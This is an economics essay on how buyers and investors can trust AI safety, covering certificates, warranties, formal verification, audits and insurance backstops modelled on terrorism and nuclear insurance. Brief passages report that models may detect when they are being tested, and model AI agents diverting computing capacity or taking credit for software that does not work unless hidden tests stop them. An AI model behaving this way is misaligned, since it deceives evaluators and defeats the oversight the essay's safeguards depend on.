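In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can break down when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Buyers who can't tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon" in American slang) will pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for some owners of good cars, so they don't sell. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

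The same could happen with AI. Suppose a safe diagnostic system is worth $10 million to a hospital and costs its maker $4 million to supply. An unsafe one looks identical, costs $1 million to supply and leaves the hospital $6 million worse off. If a fifth of the systems on sale are unsafe, a hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most, in millions of dollars:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8

The unsafe systems lower the price of every safe one by $3.2 million. If more than 37.5% of systems are unsafe, the hospital won't pay the $4 million it costs to supply a safe one. The makers of safe systems then leave the market, and hospitals realise that only unsafe systems remain. Sales stop, and hospitals go without safe systems that are worth $6 million more than they cost to supply.

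Ambiguity aversion can stop sales sooner. If hospitals know only that between 10% and 50% of systems are unsafe, a hospital that assumes the average of 30% will pay up to $5.2 million, which is enough to keep safe systems on sale. A hospital that assumes the worst case of 50% will pay at most $2 million, which is not enough.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument to spending on safety. It argues that a developer that pays for safety teams and hires people to attack its own models can't charge more for the result, because customers can't tell that developer from one that only advertises its caution. Investors have the same difficulty. In a survey the paper cites, of 56 people in venture capital, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likelier to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability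 to assess risks as good.

The paper also cites surveys by Bain and IBM in which firms that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. That fits the claim that safety encourages investment, though well-run companies may be better at both. The paper argues for certification, and a survey of 56 people is small.

Honest sellers could in principle solve the problem by publishing their test results. If anyone could check the results and publishing cost nothing, the safest developer would publish first. Buyers would then suspect everyone who stayed silent, so the next safest would publish too, and so on until only the worst developers stayed silent. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this often fails in practice. Sellers publish flattering results, delay bad news or bury it in detail.

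Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that documenting a model's weaknesses can also hurt its developer, because regulators, competitors and people who might sue can use the record against it. A weakness the developer recorded but didn't fix may do it more harm than one it never acknowledged.

### What makes a promise of safety believable

Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if it costs the bad sellers enough more to send that imitation is unprofitable. A web page promising responsible AI costs careful and careless developers the same, so it doesn't help buyers tell them apart.

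A certificate helps buyers tell safe systems from unsafe ones if unsafe systems usually fail the test required to get it. In the hospital example, a reliable certificate that cost $1 million would raise the price of a safe system from $6.8 million to as much as $10 million, so the makers of safe systems would buy one. Hospitals would then refuse any system without a certificate.

A warranty can deter makers from selling unsafe systems as safe, even without a test. Suppose a safe system fails in 1% of hospitals and an unsafe one in 20%, and makers promise to pay each hospital where their system fails. A maker that passed off an unsafe system as safe could sell it for $10 million and keep $9 million after supply costs. A warranty of more than $45 million would make this unprofitable, because a 20% chance of paying $45 million costs $9 million on average. With a $45 million warranty, the maker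 of a safe system would expect to pay only $450,000.

Warranties are much less useful against catastrophic failures. If the maker of the unsafe system has only $25 million, it expects to pay at most $5 million, so it can offer the warranty and still expect a $4 million profit. Rarer failures also require larger warranties. If the unsafe system failed in only one hospital in 1,000, the warranty would have to exceed $9 billion to deter the unsafe system's maker from matching it, and very few companies could pay that.

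Certificates have worked reasonably well in some everyday markets. Erlei and colleagues describe studies in which restaurants improved their hygiene and customers moved to cleaner ones once inspectors' grades became easy to see. Public ratings in health care also changed patients' choices, but they encouraged some providers to be selective about whom they treated. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on a certifier's test without making it safer in other situations. Most of the evidence comes from products that are fairly simple to regulate, unlike general-purpose AI.

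### How accurate a test has to be

The $100 million project from the earlier sections has a 5% chance of a disaster that costs the firm $400 million in all. Suppose the firm can buy an immediate test for $2 million. If the test catches every unsafe system, testing first is worth:

0.95 × 30 − 2 = 26.5

If the test misses half of the unsafe systems, a 2.5% chance of disaster remains:

0.95 × 30 − 0.025 × 400 − 2 = 16.5

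| What the firm does | No rival | A rival would take 10% of the prize within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Invests without a test | $8.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Waits a year to learn | $25.9 million | $14.7 million |
| Buys a test that catches every unsafe system | $26.5 million | $26.5 million |
| Buys a test that catches half of them | $16.5 million | $16.5 million |

With the perfect test, the firm can invest at once whether or not it has a rival, and no unsafe project goes ahead. This is the best case for the claim that verifying safety allows delayed investment to go ahead. With the weaker test, a firm without a rival still waits, but a firm with a rival buys the test and invests if the system passes.

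A firm without a rival prefers testing to waiting only if the test catches at least 97% of unsafe systems, but for a firm with a rival, 41% is enough. Even if the test caught every unsafe system, a firm without a rival would rather wait if the test also rejected more than about 2% of safe ones.

Suppose there are 1,000 such projects, each with a rival, and on average 50 are unsafe. Without a test, every firm waits a year, learns whether its system is safe, and drops it if it isn't. With the weaker test, 975 systems pass, including 25 unsafe ones. The certificate brings forward 950 good projects by a year but causes 25 disasters that waiting would have prevented. If the firms could learn nothing by waiting, however, they would have invested in all 1,000 projects, and the same test would have prevented 25 disasters. A regulator would therefore need to know what firms would do without a weak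 certificate before promoting one.

The weaker test saves an average of $10 million for a firm that pays full damages, but only $2.5 million for a firm that would never pay damages. The second firm would skip the test if it cost $3 million, so customers or regulators may have to insist on it.

An ambiguity-averse firm could gain the most from a certificate. The firm in the earlier example plans for a 9% chance of disaster and values investing at −$8.7 million. The weaker test raises that value to $7.3 million, prompting an investment the firm might otherwise never make.

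But this firm will invest only if it is sure that the test catches at least 30% of unsafe systems. Engineers can measure a test's accuracy for common faults by planting some and counting how many it finds. Researchers can also plant dangerous behaviour in an AI model, but they can't be sure that a real catastrophic failure would look the same. The test's accuracy is then another unknown probability, and the firm may refuse to rely on the certificate for the same reason it refused the project.

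### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose between AI systems when some are unreliable "lemons". They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions. Participants judged whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons about 15%. Participants earned an extra £0.10 for each correct answer and found out after each decision whether it was right.

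The researchers varied the number of lemons among the ten systems and what participants could see about each system. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A separate group of 30 people, who faced nine lemons, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

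| Lemons among the ten systems | Decisions that participants handed to AI, with or without accuracy scores | Extra correct answers in ten when participants saw accuracy scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 33% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Accuracy scores had no clear effect on how often people used AI, but they did help people choose better systems. They cut the odds of picking a lemon by 91% when there were three lemons and by 55% when there were nine. With nine lemons, a high score was a poor guide because three of the four high-scoring systems were lemons.

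Complete information raised adoption. People who could identify the good system handed it 58% of their decisions, compared with about a third in the other groups that faced nine lemons. They would have earned more by using it nearly every time, and relying so much on their own judgment lost them around a fifth of their possible earnings. The researchers suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. If hospital managers behave similarly, even a perfect certificate would produce only part of the adoption that would benefit them.

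Most real certificates, like the accuracy scores in the experiment, give incomplete information. The experiment is therefore better evidence that certificates improve buyers' choices than that they increase adoption. Doctors may respond differently from online volunteers, but uncertainty can affect them too. In a study the researchers cite, radiologists made better decisions with AI when its signal was certain but failed to adjust their beliefs properly when it was uncertain.

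These results don't measure how people respond to a possible catastrophe. A bad choice cost participants ten pence, they saw their mistakes immediately, and they encountered lemons constantly. A hospital manager might work for decades without seeing the rare failure that a certificate is supposed to rule out. The researchers also fixed the prices and gave sellers no chance to leave, so the market could not collapse in the way Akerlof described. Participants bore the cost of their own mistakes, whereas most victims of a catastrophic failure would have had no part in choosing the system.

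### Proofs about software

A mathematical proof is the strongest certificate software can have. Testers can try a program on millions of inputs, but usually not on all of them. In formal verification, an engineer states a property, such as "this program never writes outside its own memory", and proves that it holds for every permitted input. A separate program checks each step, so customers don't have to trust the person who wrote the proof.

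Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's October 2026 announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. The announcement describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source software libraries.

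RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language report, says the project used Claude to turn existing tests into mathematical specifications and then prove that 239 entry points (the places where other programs call the libraries) would not cause a crash under stated conditions. Rocq, an independent tool, checked the proofs. Claude also found bugs that testers had missed for years, fixed them and wrote new proofs for the repaired software. One bug, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

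Each proof guarantees only the stated properties, for the stated inputs and under the stated assumptions. The project covered programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, RISC-V, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. The proofs also depend on correct specifications. If Claude misunderstood the purpose of a test, Rocq would still accept a correct proof of the wrong property.

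Proofs like these could make some adopters more confident. A hospital worried about hackers has less to fear from software whose libraries can't crash in ways attackers exploit. But the project verified conventional software, and a large AI model is much harder to verify. Nobody has managed to express "this model never helps anyone make a biological weapon" as a mathematical property of the billions of numbers in the model.

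### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending this approach to AI systems themselves. Developers would combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

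A hypothetical AI system that sets insulin doses would have a world model of how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that blood sugar not fall below a dangerous level, and the verifier might prove that the chance of such a fall is less than one in a million per dose. A hospital could use that figure in an ordinary investment decision. But if the world model left out another drug that the patient takes, the patient could collapse even though the proof was correct.

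In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that people can prove things about mathematical models but not about the physical world, and that the AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model in enough detail. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that guarantees vary in strength, and they describe weaker and stronger versions of each component of their approach.

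The proofs for the 123 libraries weaken the older complaint that verification takes too much labour, because Claude can now do much of the work. They do not address Dickson's objection, since engineers can verify a library without modelling patients, governments or terrorists. Useful guarantees will therefore probably come first for systems that do one job in well-understood conditions. They would help adopters of those systems long before they helped anyone decide whether to release a general-purpose model.

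### Evaluators and auditors

For general-purpose models, outsiders rely mainly on evaluations, in which they try to make the model do something dangerous and record what happens. Evaluations can demonstrate a danger but can't prove that none exists. Models may also detect that they are being tested, as Anthropic warned its investors. Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR no longer considers pre-release tests sufficient on their own. Evaluators usually examine the model alone, but safety in a hospital, for example, depends on its staff, its procedures and what it connects the model to.

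Governments could certify AI models, but the American government has not yet done so. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the June 2026 order asks developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, the order creates no licence, and the benchmark for deciding which models qualify is classified. Customers therefore can't treat a model as certified just because the government has examined it.

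Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have also agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the same date, they are to announce a process for monitoring whether their models access digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then.

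The standards may come a month after the auditors, so the first auditors may have little to measure companies against. An auditor can confirm that a company follows its own rules without knowing whether those rules would prevent a disaster.

Auditors also have a reason to please whoever hires them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The six AI companies will hire their own auditors, so investors have reason to be cautious about favourable reports.

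| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of software | A stated property holds for all the stated inputs | Other faults, and the behaviour of AI models that use the software |
| Outside evaluation | Evaluators did not find the dangers they looked for | Dangers that the model hid, and later changes in how people use it |
| Company audit | The company followed its safety rules | Whether the rules are strict enough |
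| Guaranteed safe AI, if developers can build it | The system meets its specification in the world model | Anything missing from the specification or the world model |

There may also be too few people to do the checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI is lowering the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of verifying it, because verification takes human time. They think AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the results within seconds. As AI takes on longer tasks, firms will find it profitable to use systems they haven't verified and leave other people with part of the risk. Automating junior jobs would make the shortage worse, since fewer people would gain the experience needed to check AI's work later.

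If Catalini and colleagues are right, many firms won't wait for verification before they invest, which would be good for AI spending but bad for safety. They also warn against using AI to check AI. Two checkers that each miss 10% of dangerous systems would together miss only 1% if their errors were unrelated, but still 10% if they shared the same blind spots.

### When more verification does not help

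Safety requirements can discourage investment even when they work. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells an AI model to competing firms, which pay for the accidents it causes. The developer may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the benefit. A minimum safety requirement increases this spending, but a strict one also reduces profits, so firms might adopt AI more slowly or the developer might leave the market. The model covers fairly minor harms, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

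Pinter finds a less obvious problem in an extension of his model, in which AI agents divert computing capacity from useful work. Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that stop a coding agent from getting credit for software that doesn't do its job. If a firm verifies with intensity s, the agent's reward for diversion is:

ψ(s) = ψ₀ × e^(−s)

Here, ψ₀ is the reward without verification. The cost of verification rises with the square of s, so cutting the reward to a quarter of ψ₀ costs four times as much as halving it.

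Agents divert less when firms verify more, but society doesn't necessarily gain. If all firms verify more, they produce more and bid up wages, which encourages some diversion again, as it does when they all add capacity. In the one-sector version of the model, firms would buy slightly too much verification if there were no common danger. A common danger gives verification an added safety benefit, which may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

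Society gains in his model if all firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. Better control makes up for the lost capacity, so useful output hardly changes at first, while agents divert less and a disaster becomes less likely. The gain comes from having slightly less AI capacity under better control, which is almost the opposite of using verification to enable more investment.

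Verification can also mean checking on a rival. In Tan's model, rivals race partly because neither knows how close the other is to deploying. They could find out through independent safety audits and monitoring of each other's computers. In the earlier example, racing starts when the prize reaches 12.5, although the leader expects to lose money until the prize reaches 37.5. A leader that knows its rival is years behind does not have to start racing at 12.5 and can spend the time on safety.

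The model gives the chance that the AI is safe after a time τ of research as:

p = 1 − e^(−λτ)

λ measures how quickly safety research succeeds. If the leader has reached an 80% chance of safety, continuing the research for 50% longer would raise that chance to 91% and lower the leader's break-even prize from 37.5 to 20.8. In this case, verification delays deployment but makes the investment more likely to be worthwhile.

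Monitoring may calm the race only temporarily, because it also lets the weaker rival see when the leader is nearly ready. The weaker rival may then rush out an unsafe system rather than lose everything. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. To stop the rivals from racing too early, the weaker rival would have to keep 40% of the prize if the chance of safety were 80%, and 49% if the disaster were also ten times as harmful.

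Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause would work, because they leave each side's gains and losses unchanged. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues are more hopeful in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). Developers in their model can choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and the pledges depend on other developers or an institution punishing those who sign and then break them. The researchers find that such pledges lead to good outcomes for society, while punishing all risky development can suppress useful innovation.

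The size of the punishment needed depends on the quality of the audits. Suppose two firms with the $100 million project promise each other to wait a year for safety results, and neither would ever pay damages. If both keep the promise, each expects $25.9 million. A firm that breaks it and invests at once takes a tenth of its rival's prize. That raises its own prize from $130 million to $143 million, so it expects:

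0.95 × 143 − 100 = 35.9

The firm gains about $10 million by breaking the promise. If auditors caught every breach, a fine of slightly more than $10 million would be enough to make both firms keep the promise. If they caught only half, the fine would have to be about $20 million. With no fine, the firm would still gain by breaking its promise, even if auditors caught every breach. A firm that had to pay full damages would expect only $20.9 million from going early, so it would keep the promise without a fine.

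The six companies' commitments to the White House are voluntary, so auditors will restrain the companies only if customers, investors or the government penalize those that get bad reports.

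## Insurance pools and state backstops

If a firm can't prove its AI system is safe, insurers, groups of developers or governments could still promise to pay if the system fails. Such a promise would compensate the victims of disasters that people survive and might persuade some hesitant firms to invest. But insurance at a fair price does little to encourage a firm that cares only about its average profit, and free government protection encourages investment by leaving taxpayers with part of the loss.

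### What insurance changes for the firm

The $100 million project has a 5% chance of a disaster that costs the firm $300 million in damages. A fair premium, which exactly covers the expected claims, is 5% of $300 million, or $15 million. With that insurance, investing now is worth, in millions of dollars:

0.95 × 130 − 15 − 100 = 8.5

Insurance at a premium of $15 million doesn't change the value of investing for a firm that considers only average outcomes, because the premium equals the average loss from a 5% chance of paying $300 million. The firm still prefers to wait a year, because waiting is worth $25.9 million, or $14.7 million if a rival would take 10% of the prize. Real insurers also charge for their costs and capital, and a premium of $20 million would reduce the value of investing to $3.5 million.

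Now suppose the government offers a free backstop, a promise to pay all damages above $100 million. Investing now is then worth:

0.95 × 130 − 0.05 × 100 − 100 = 18.5

A firm without a rival still waits, but a firm with one invests at once and gains $3.8 million. The public takes on an expected cost of $10 million. If the government charged the firm that $10 million, investing would be worth $8.5 million again and the firm would wait, so the backstop changes the decision only because it is subsidized.

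Protection can also cause moral hazard, or taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The table shows how much the firm would pay for the previous section's test, which catches half of all unsafe systems.

| Who pays the damages | Value of investing now, without the test | Most the firm would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | $8.5 million | $10 million |
| An insurer that lowers the premium if the system passes | $8.5 million | $10 million |
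| An insurer that charges $15 million either way | $8.5 million | $2.9 million |
| The firm up to $100 million, then a free backstop | $18.5 million | $5 million |

An insurer that understands the test would cut the premium to about $7.7 million for a system that passes, so the firm has as much incentive to test as it had without insurance. If the insurer can't tell a good test from a bad one, the firm loses most of that incentive.

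Fair insurance matters more to firms that can't judge a large loss by its expected cost alone. If a firm had to abandon other projects worth $200 million to raise $300 million at short notice, the expected cost of a disaster would rise by $10 million. Investing would then be worth −$1.5 million without insurance and $8.5 million with it. Insurance also benefits a risk-averse owner, who would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk of a large one. And if a bank will lend only to insured projects, a firm that needs the loan can't start without cover, however good the project is.

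Insurance can also help an ambiguity-averse firm, but in this example only if the insurer is less ambiguity-averse than the firm. The firm that plans for a 9% chance of disaster values investing at −$8.7 million. If an insurer bases its premium on the average of 5% and charges $15 million, the firm values investing at $3.3 million. An insurer that also planned for 9% would charge $27 million, and the value would return to −$8.7 million.

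### When insurers stopped covering terrorism

American insurers proved very averse to unknown odds after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before the attacks, they included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and the price of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

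*Terrorism Insurance* (Hillman 2002), testimony to Congress from its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes insurers' withdrawal from terrorism coverage. Reinsurers, which insure the insurers, stopped covering terrorism first, mostly when their contracts came up for renewal in January 2002. Ordinary insurers then faced the whole risk and began to exclude it too. By late February, 45 states had approved a standard exclusion. Insurers told the GAO that they could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how much damage they would do.

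Lenders required terrorism cover, which made its scarcity a problem for builders, buyers and owners. A New York contractor said its bank would not finance a 30-storey apartment building without terrorism cover, which no insurer would sell at any price. A prospective buyer of another building needed $300 million of cover and was quoted $6 million a year, eight times the building's whole insurance budget, so the sale fell through. The owners of a large shopping mall went to court after their lender bought terrorism insurance on their behalf and demanded $750,000 for it.

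Hillman could not verify each story and warned against drawing firm conclusions about the economy from such cases. A survey that September, reported in the construction magazine ENR's *Survey* (2002), counted $11.5 billion of delayed or abandoned property deals. But 21 of the 28 respondents had managed to buy terrorism insurance that year, though for many of them the cover was probably expensive and incomplete.

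### Did the federal backstop restart construction?

President Bush said in October 2002 that projects worth over $15.5 billion could not go ahead for lack of insurance. The next month he signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised federal help with claims. In 2003, each insurer would pay losses up to 7% of its previous year's premiums, and the government would pay 90% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $500 million in claims would have paid $70 million plus a tenth of the remaining $430 million, or $113 million in all.

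Insurers paid nothing in advance for this protection. The government could later recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies, and total payments were capped at $100 billion. The programme also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, which could be the worst.

If a lack of insurance had been holding back profitable construction, news of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act should have raised the share prices of builders, property companies and banks. *An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 13 events, from the first proposals to the signing. For each event, it measured how far share prices moved beyond what the wider market would explain.

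In the 11 trading days around the Senate's vote on the Act, shares in property insurers fell 2.95% and shares in insurance brokers fell 5.03%. Shares in property companies, banks and transport firms also fell, while shares in construction companies showed no clear change. When negotiations collapsed in December 2001 and the Act seemed to have failed, shares in banks and property companies rose.

Brown and colleagues suggest several reasons. The Act took away insurers' right to refuse terrorism cover. Free federal reinsurance also made it hard for private reinsurers to return. They had returned after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when prices rose, new money came in and prices fell again. Investors may also have expected a more generous rescue after the next attack than the Act provided.

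Share prices are an imperfect measure of construction activity. The construction sample had no more than 28 companies, and small contractors with stalled projects might not have been publicly listed. But other figures agree with the share prices. In *Federal Terrorism Reinsurance*, Holtz-Eakin (2005), who directed the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), found little measurable effect on office building, construction jobs or large banks' construction loans, although he noted that the recent recession could have hidden an effect. Banks had not tightened commercial lending much in the six months after the attacks. The extra interest that investors demanded on bundles of commercial mortgages was lower in the summer of 2002 than before September 2001.

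The Act did succeed in the insurance market. Holtz-Eakin reports that the price of terrorism insurance fell by half from early 2003 to late 2004, and that the share of large companies buying it rose from 26% to 44% in a year. In a 2004 study for the insurance industry, Analysis Group also credited the Act with steadying the economy, but that effect is much harder to find in the data.

The loss of terrorism insurance stopped some construction projects, mainly large ones in places that looked like targets, but there is little sign of a freeze across the economy. Trout and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they write that it "froze" construction. One reason construction continued is that lenders had another way to spread the risk. An investor who owned small parts of mortgages in twenty cities didn't need each building to have insurance. Spreading risk this way would work less well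 for AI if borrowers in all twenty cities relied on the same model.

Holtz-Eakin also worried that cheap cover gives owners less reason to strengthen buildings or move staff away from likely targets, though nobody had measured the size of this effect. Congress designed the programme to last three years, then renewed it in 2005 and 2007, according to CBO's *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk*. A government that offers a temporary backstop for AI may find it just as hard to withdraw.

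### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI in one respect, because the government arranged the insurance before any disaster happened. When private companies first had the chance to build reactors, most utilities refused without affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident and divides the cost into layers.

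| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, from the reactor owner's premiums | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | All reactor owners, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge | All reactor owners | Up to 5% more, or about $0.75 billion |
| Anything above that | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

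These amounts, from the Congressional Research Service (CRS, 2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), total about $16.3 billion. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the third layer, but the law only commits Congress to consider whether victims need more.

The limit subsidizes reactor owners because they don't have to insure against larger losses. Economists' estimates of the subsidy vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor each year in 1990, Heyes and Liston-Heyes reduced that to $2.3 million in 1998, and the CBO used a figure of about $600,000 in 2008. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, about $84 billion would be above the limit. The subsidy would then be worth $840,000 per reactor each year if the yearly chance of such an accident were one in 100,000, and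 $8.4 million if it were one in 10,000.

NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* says that the Act's liability limit helped encourage investment, and the utilities' earlier refusal to build supports that. But utilities had an obvious reason to say they couldn't build without a limit, and the government was also paying for research and helping with early reactors at the time. The Act probably removed a real obstacle, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the other government support.

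The state backstop for nuclear accidents did not keep American utilities ordering reactors, because protection against a rare disaster can't make an investment profitable if it loses money in ordinary years. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, then ordered no more until the late 2000s. Electricity demand had grown more slowly than they expected, reactors took longer and cost more to build than planned, and high interest rates made the delays expensive. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 brought stricter rules and more public opposition, but orders had already stopped by then.

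The Act weakens reactor owners' incentive to be careful in one way and strengthens it in others. After a $10 billion accident, private insurers would pay the first $500 million and the pool would collect $100 million for each reactor. The owner of the failed reactor would pay the pool the same amount per reactor as every other owner, though it would also lose its plant. But owners who share the bill have a reason to watch one another, and the insurers have nuclear engineers inspect plants and charge more for those rated as riskier.

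Those insurers also proved good at pricing an event they had hardly seen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. The government's main estimate was once in 20,000 years, and later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. But they priced only the first layer, and the most they will cover has hardly grown since 1957 after adjusting for inflation.

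### Proposals for AI

Trout and colleagues propose combining several arrangements for paying for catastrophic AI failures, much as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents. Each arrangement would place the cost on different people.

| Proposal | Who pays | Effect on care | If nobody can price the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | All member developers | Good if members inspect one another and the one responsible pays more | Can still work, by collecting after a disaster |
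| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for high interest | Little, unless the interest depends on safety | Investors demand a very high return or stay away |
| Narrow compulsory cover | Developers, through premiums | Good if the insurer can check their work | Works as a rough charge on risky activity |
| State top layer | Taxpayers, or developers if the state charges them | Poor without conditions or charges | The state has to guess |

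A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Nuclear operators have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and Trout and colleagues propose another for the leading AI developers. Its main advantage is that members don't have to agree beforehand on the probability of a disaster, because they can pay after one happens, as reactor owners do. Members would also employ the people who know most about the danger, and could lend them to the mutual as inspectors.

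A weakness of an AI insurance pool is that few developers would share the losses. To match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, six developers would have to pay $2.5 billion each. The richest could afford that today, but they would have to pay just after a disaster that might have sharply lowered their share prices or led governments to suspend their products. Members would also have to let competitors inspect some of their most valuable secrets.

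Equal contributions would not slow Tan's race, either, because they add the same amount to the leader's losses and the follower's. In his example, racing would still start when the prize reaches 12.5. If the developer responsible had to pay the first 50 of a loss itself, racing would not start until the prize reached 25. A mutual that wants careful members should therefore give each a large deductible, the part of a loss that the member pays before the mutual does.

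### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds draw on a larger pool of money. Investors put, say, $300 million into a safe account and receive high interest. If a specified disaster happens within a few years, the money goes to the insurer or the victims. Otherwise, the investors get it back. The payment doesn't depend on anyone staying solvent, because the money is already set aside.

Investors in a catastrophe bond need to know exactly what would trigger a payout, because a payout costs them their money. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has found a good trigger for AI. A bond might pay out if a major model went offline for two days, but a model that stayed online and gave thousands of hospitals the wrong drug doses would do far more harm without triggering the bond. A trigger based on total insurance claims would match the damage better, but claims can take years to settle.

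Investors would also want high interest. Suppose a bond has a 0.1% chance each year of being wiped out by a disaster that halves everyone's income. In the earlier example of such a disaster, an extra dollar was worth eight times as much to survivors, so investors would want about 0.8 percentage points of extra interest a year, instead of the 0.1 that would cover the expected loss. They would want still more if they disliked unknown odds or suspected that the developer knew something they didn't. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover even in the more established market for cyber insurance.

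### Making developers buy cover

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by the lead author of the AIUC report, recommends requiring insurance only from the few developers with the most advanced models, and only for named catastrophes such as biological attacks or the collapse of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, which could not be a subsidiary that insures only that developer.

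Compulsory cover has the opposite effect to a free backstop. A firm that would never pay damages values the $100 million project at $23.5 million, so it invests at once if it has a rival. If the law makes it buy $200 million of cover at the fair price of $10 million, the project is worth $13.5 million and the firm waits, because it now bears a cost that it would otherwise have left to its victims. A requirement to buy insurance may therefore slow a developer down, even though the availability of insurance may lead an adopter to invest.

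The article reports that insurers might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. It predicts that ordinary insurers would refuse to provide much more than $500 million, so a law requiring $2 billion could amount to a ban. To avoid this, the government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a more expensive joint pool if they didn't.

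If the true chance of a full payout is 0.1% a year, a premium of 10% of the limit is a hundred times the expected claims. According to the article, insurers may be unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but even a crude premium based on a developer's size would discourage it from deploying too fast. This argument is reasonable, though a crude premium would also charge careful developers for their rivals' carelessness.

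Past experience suggests that insurers cope well only with dangers they have anticipated. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some lost in court when they argued that their policies excluded the resulting losses. An insurer might therefore price the risk of an AI-assisted cyberattack tolerably well but fail to foresee the disaster that occurs.

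A broader requirement would be easier to meet but less useful. If thousands of firms had to hold $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, the largest developers would insure themselves. Insurers would compete for the other firms' business, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn the right price only as claims came in.

### A state top layer

Losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars would exceed anything these arrangements could raise. Governments can borrow after a disaster and spread the cost over time, while a private insurer would have to hold the money in advance. A $200 billion loss repaid over 20 years comes to $10 billion a year before interest.

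Taxpayers may already be providing this protection without charging for it, since few governments would leave the victims of an AI disaster without help. Trout and colleagues see this as a reason to make the promise of help explicit. The state could demand premiums, safety standards and openness in return, and give insurers summary results from classified tests of dangerous models.

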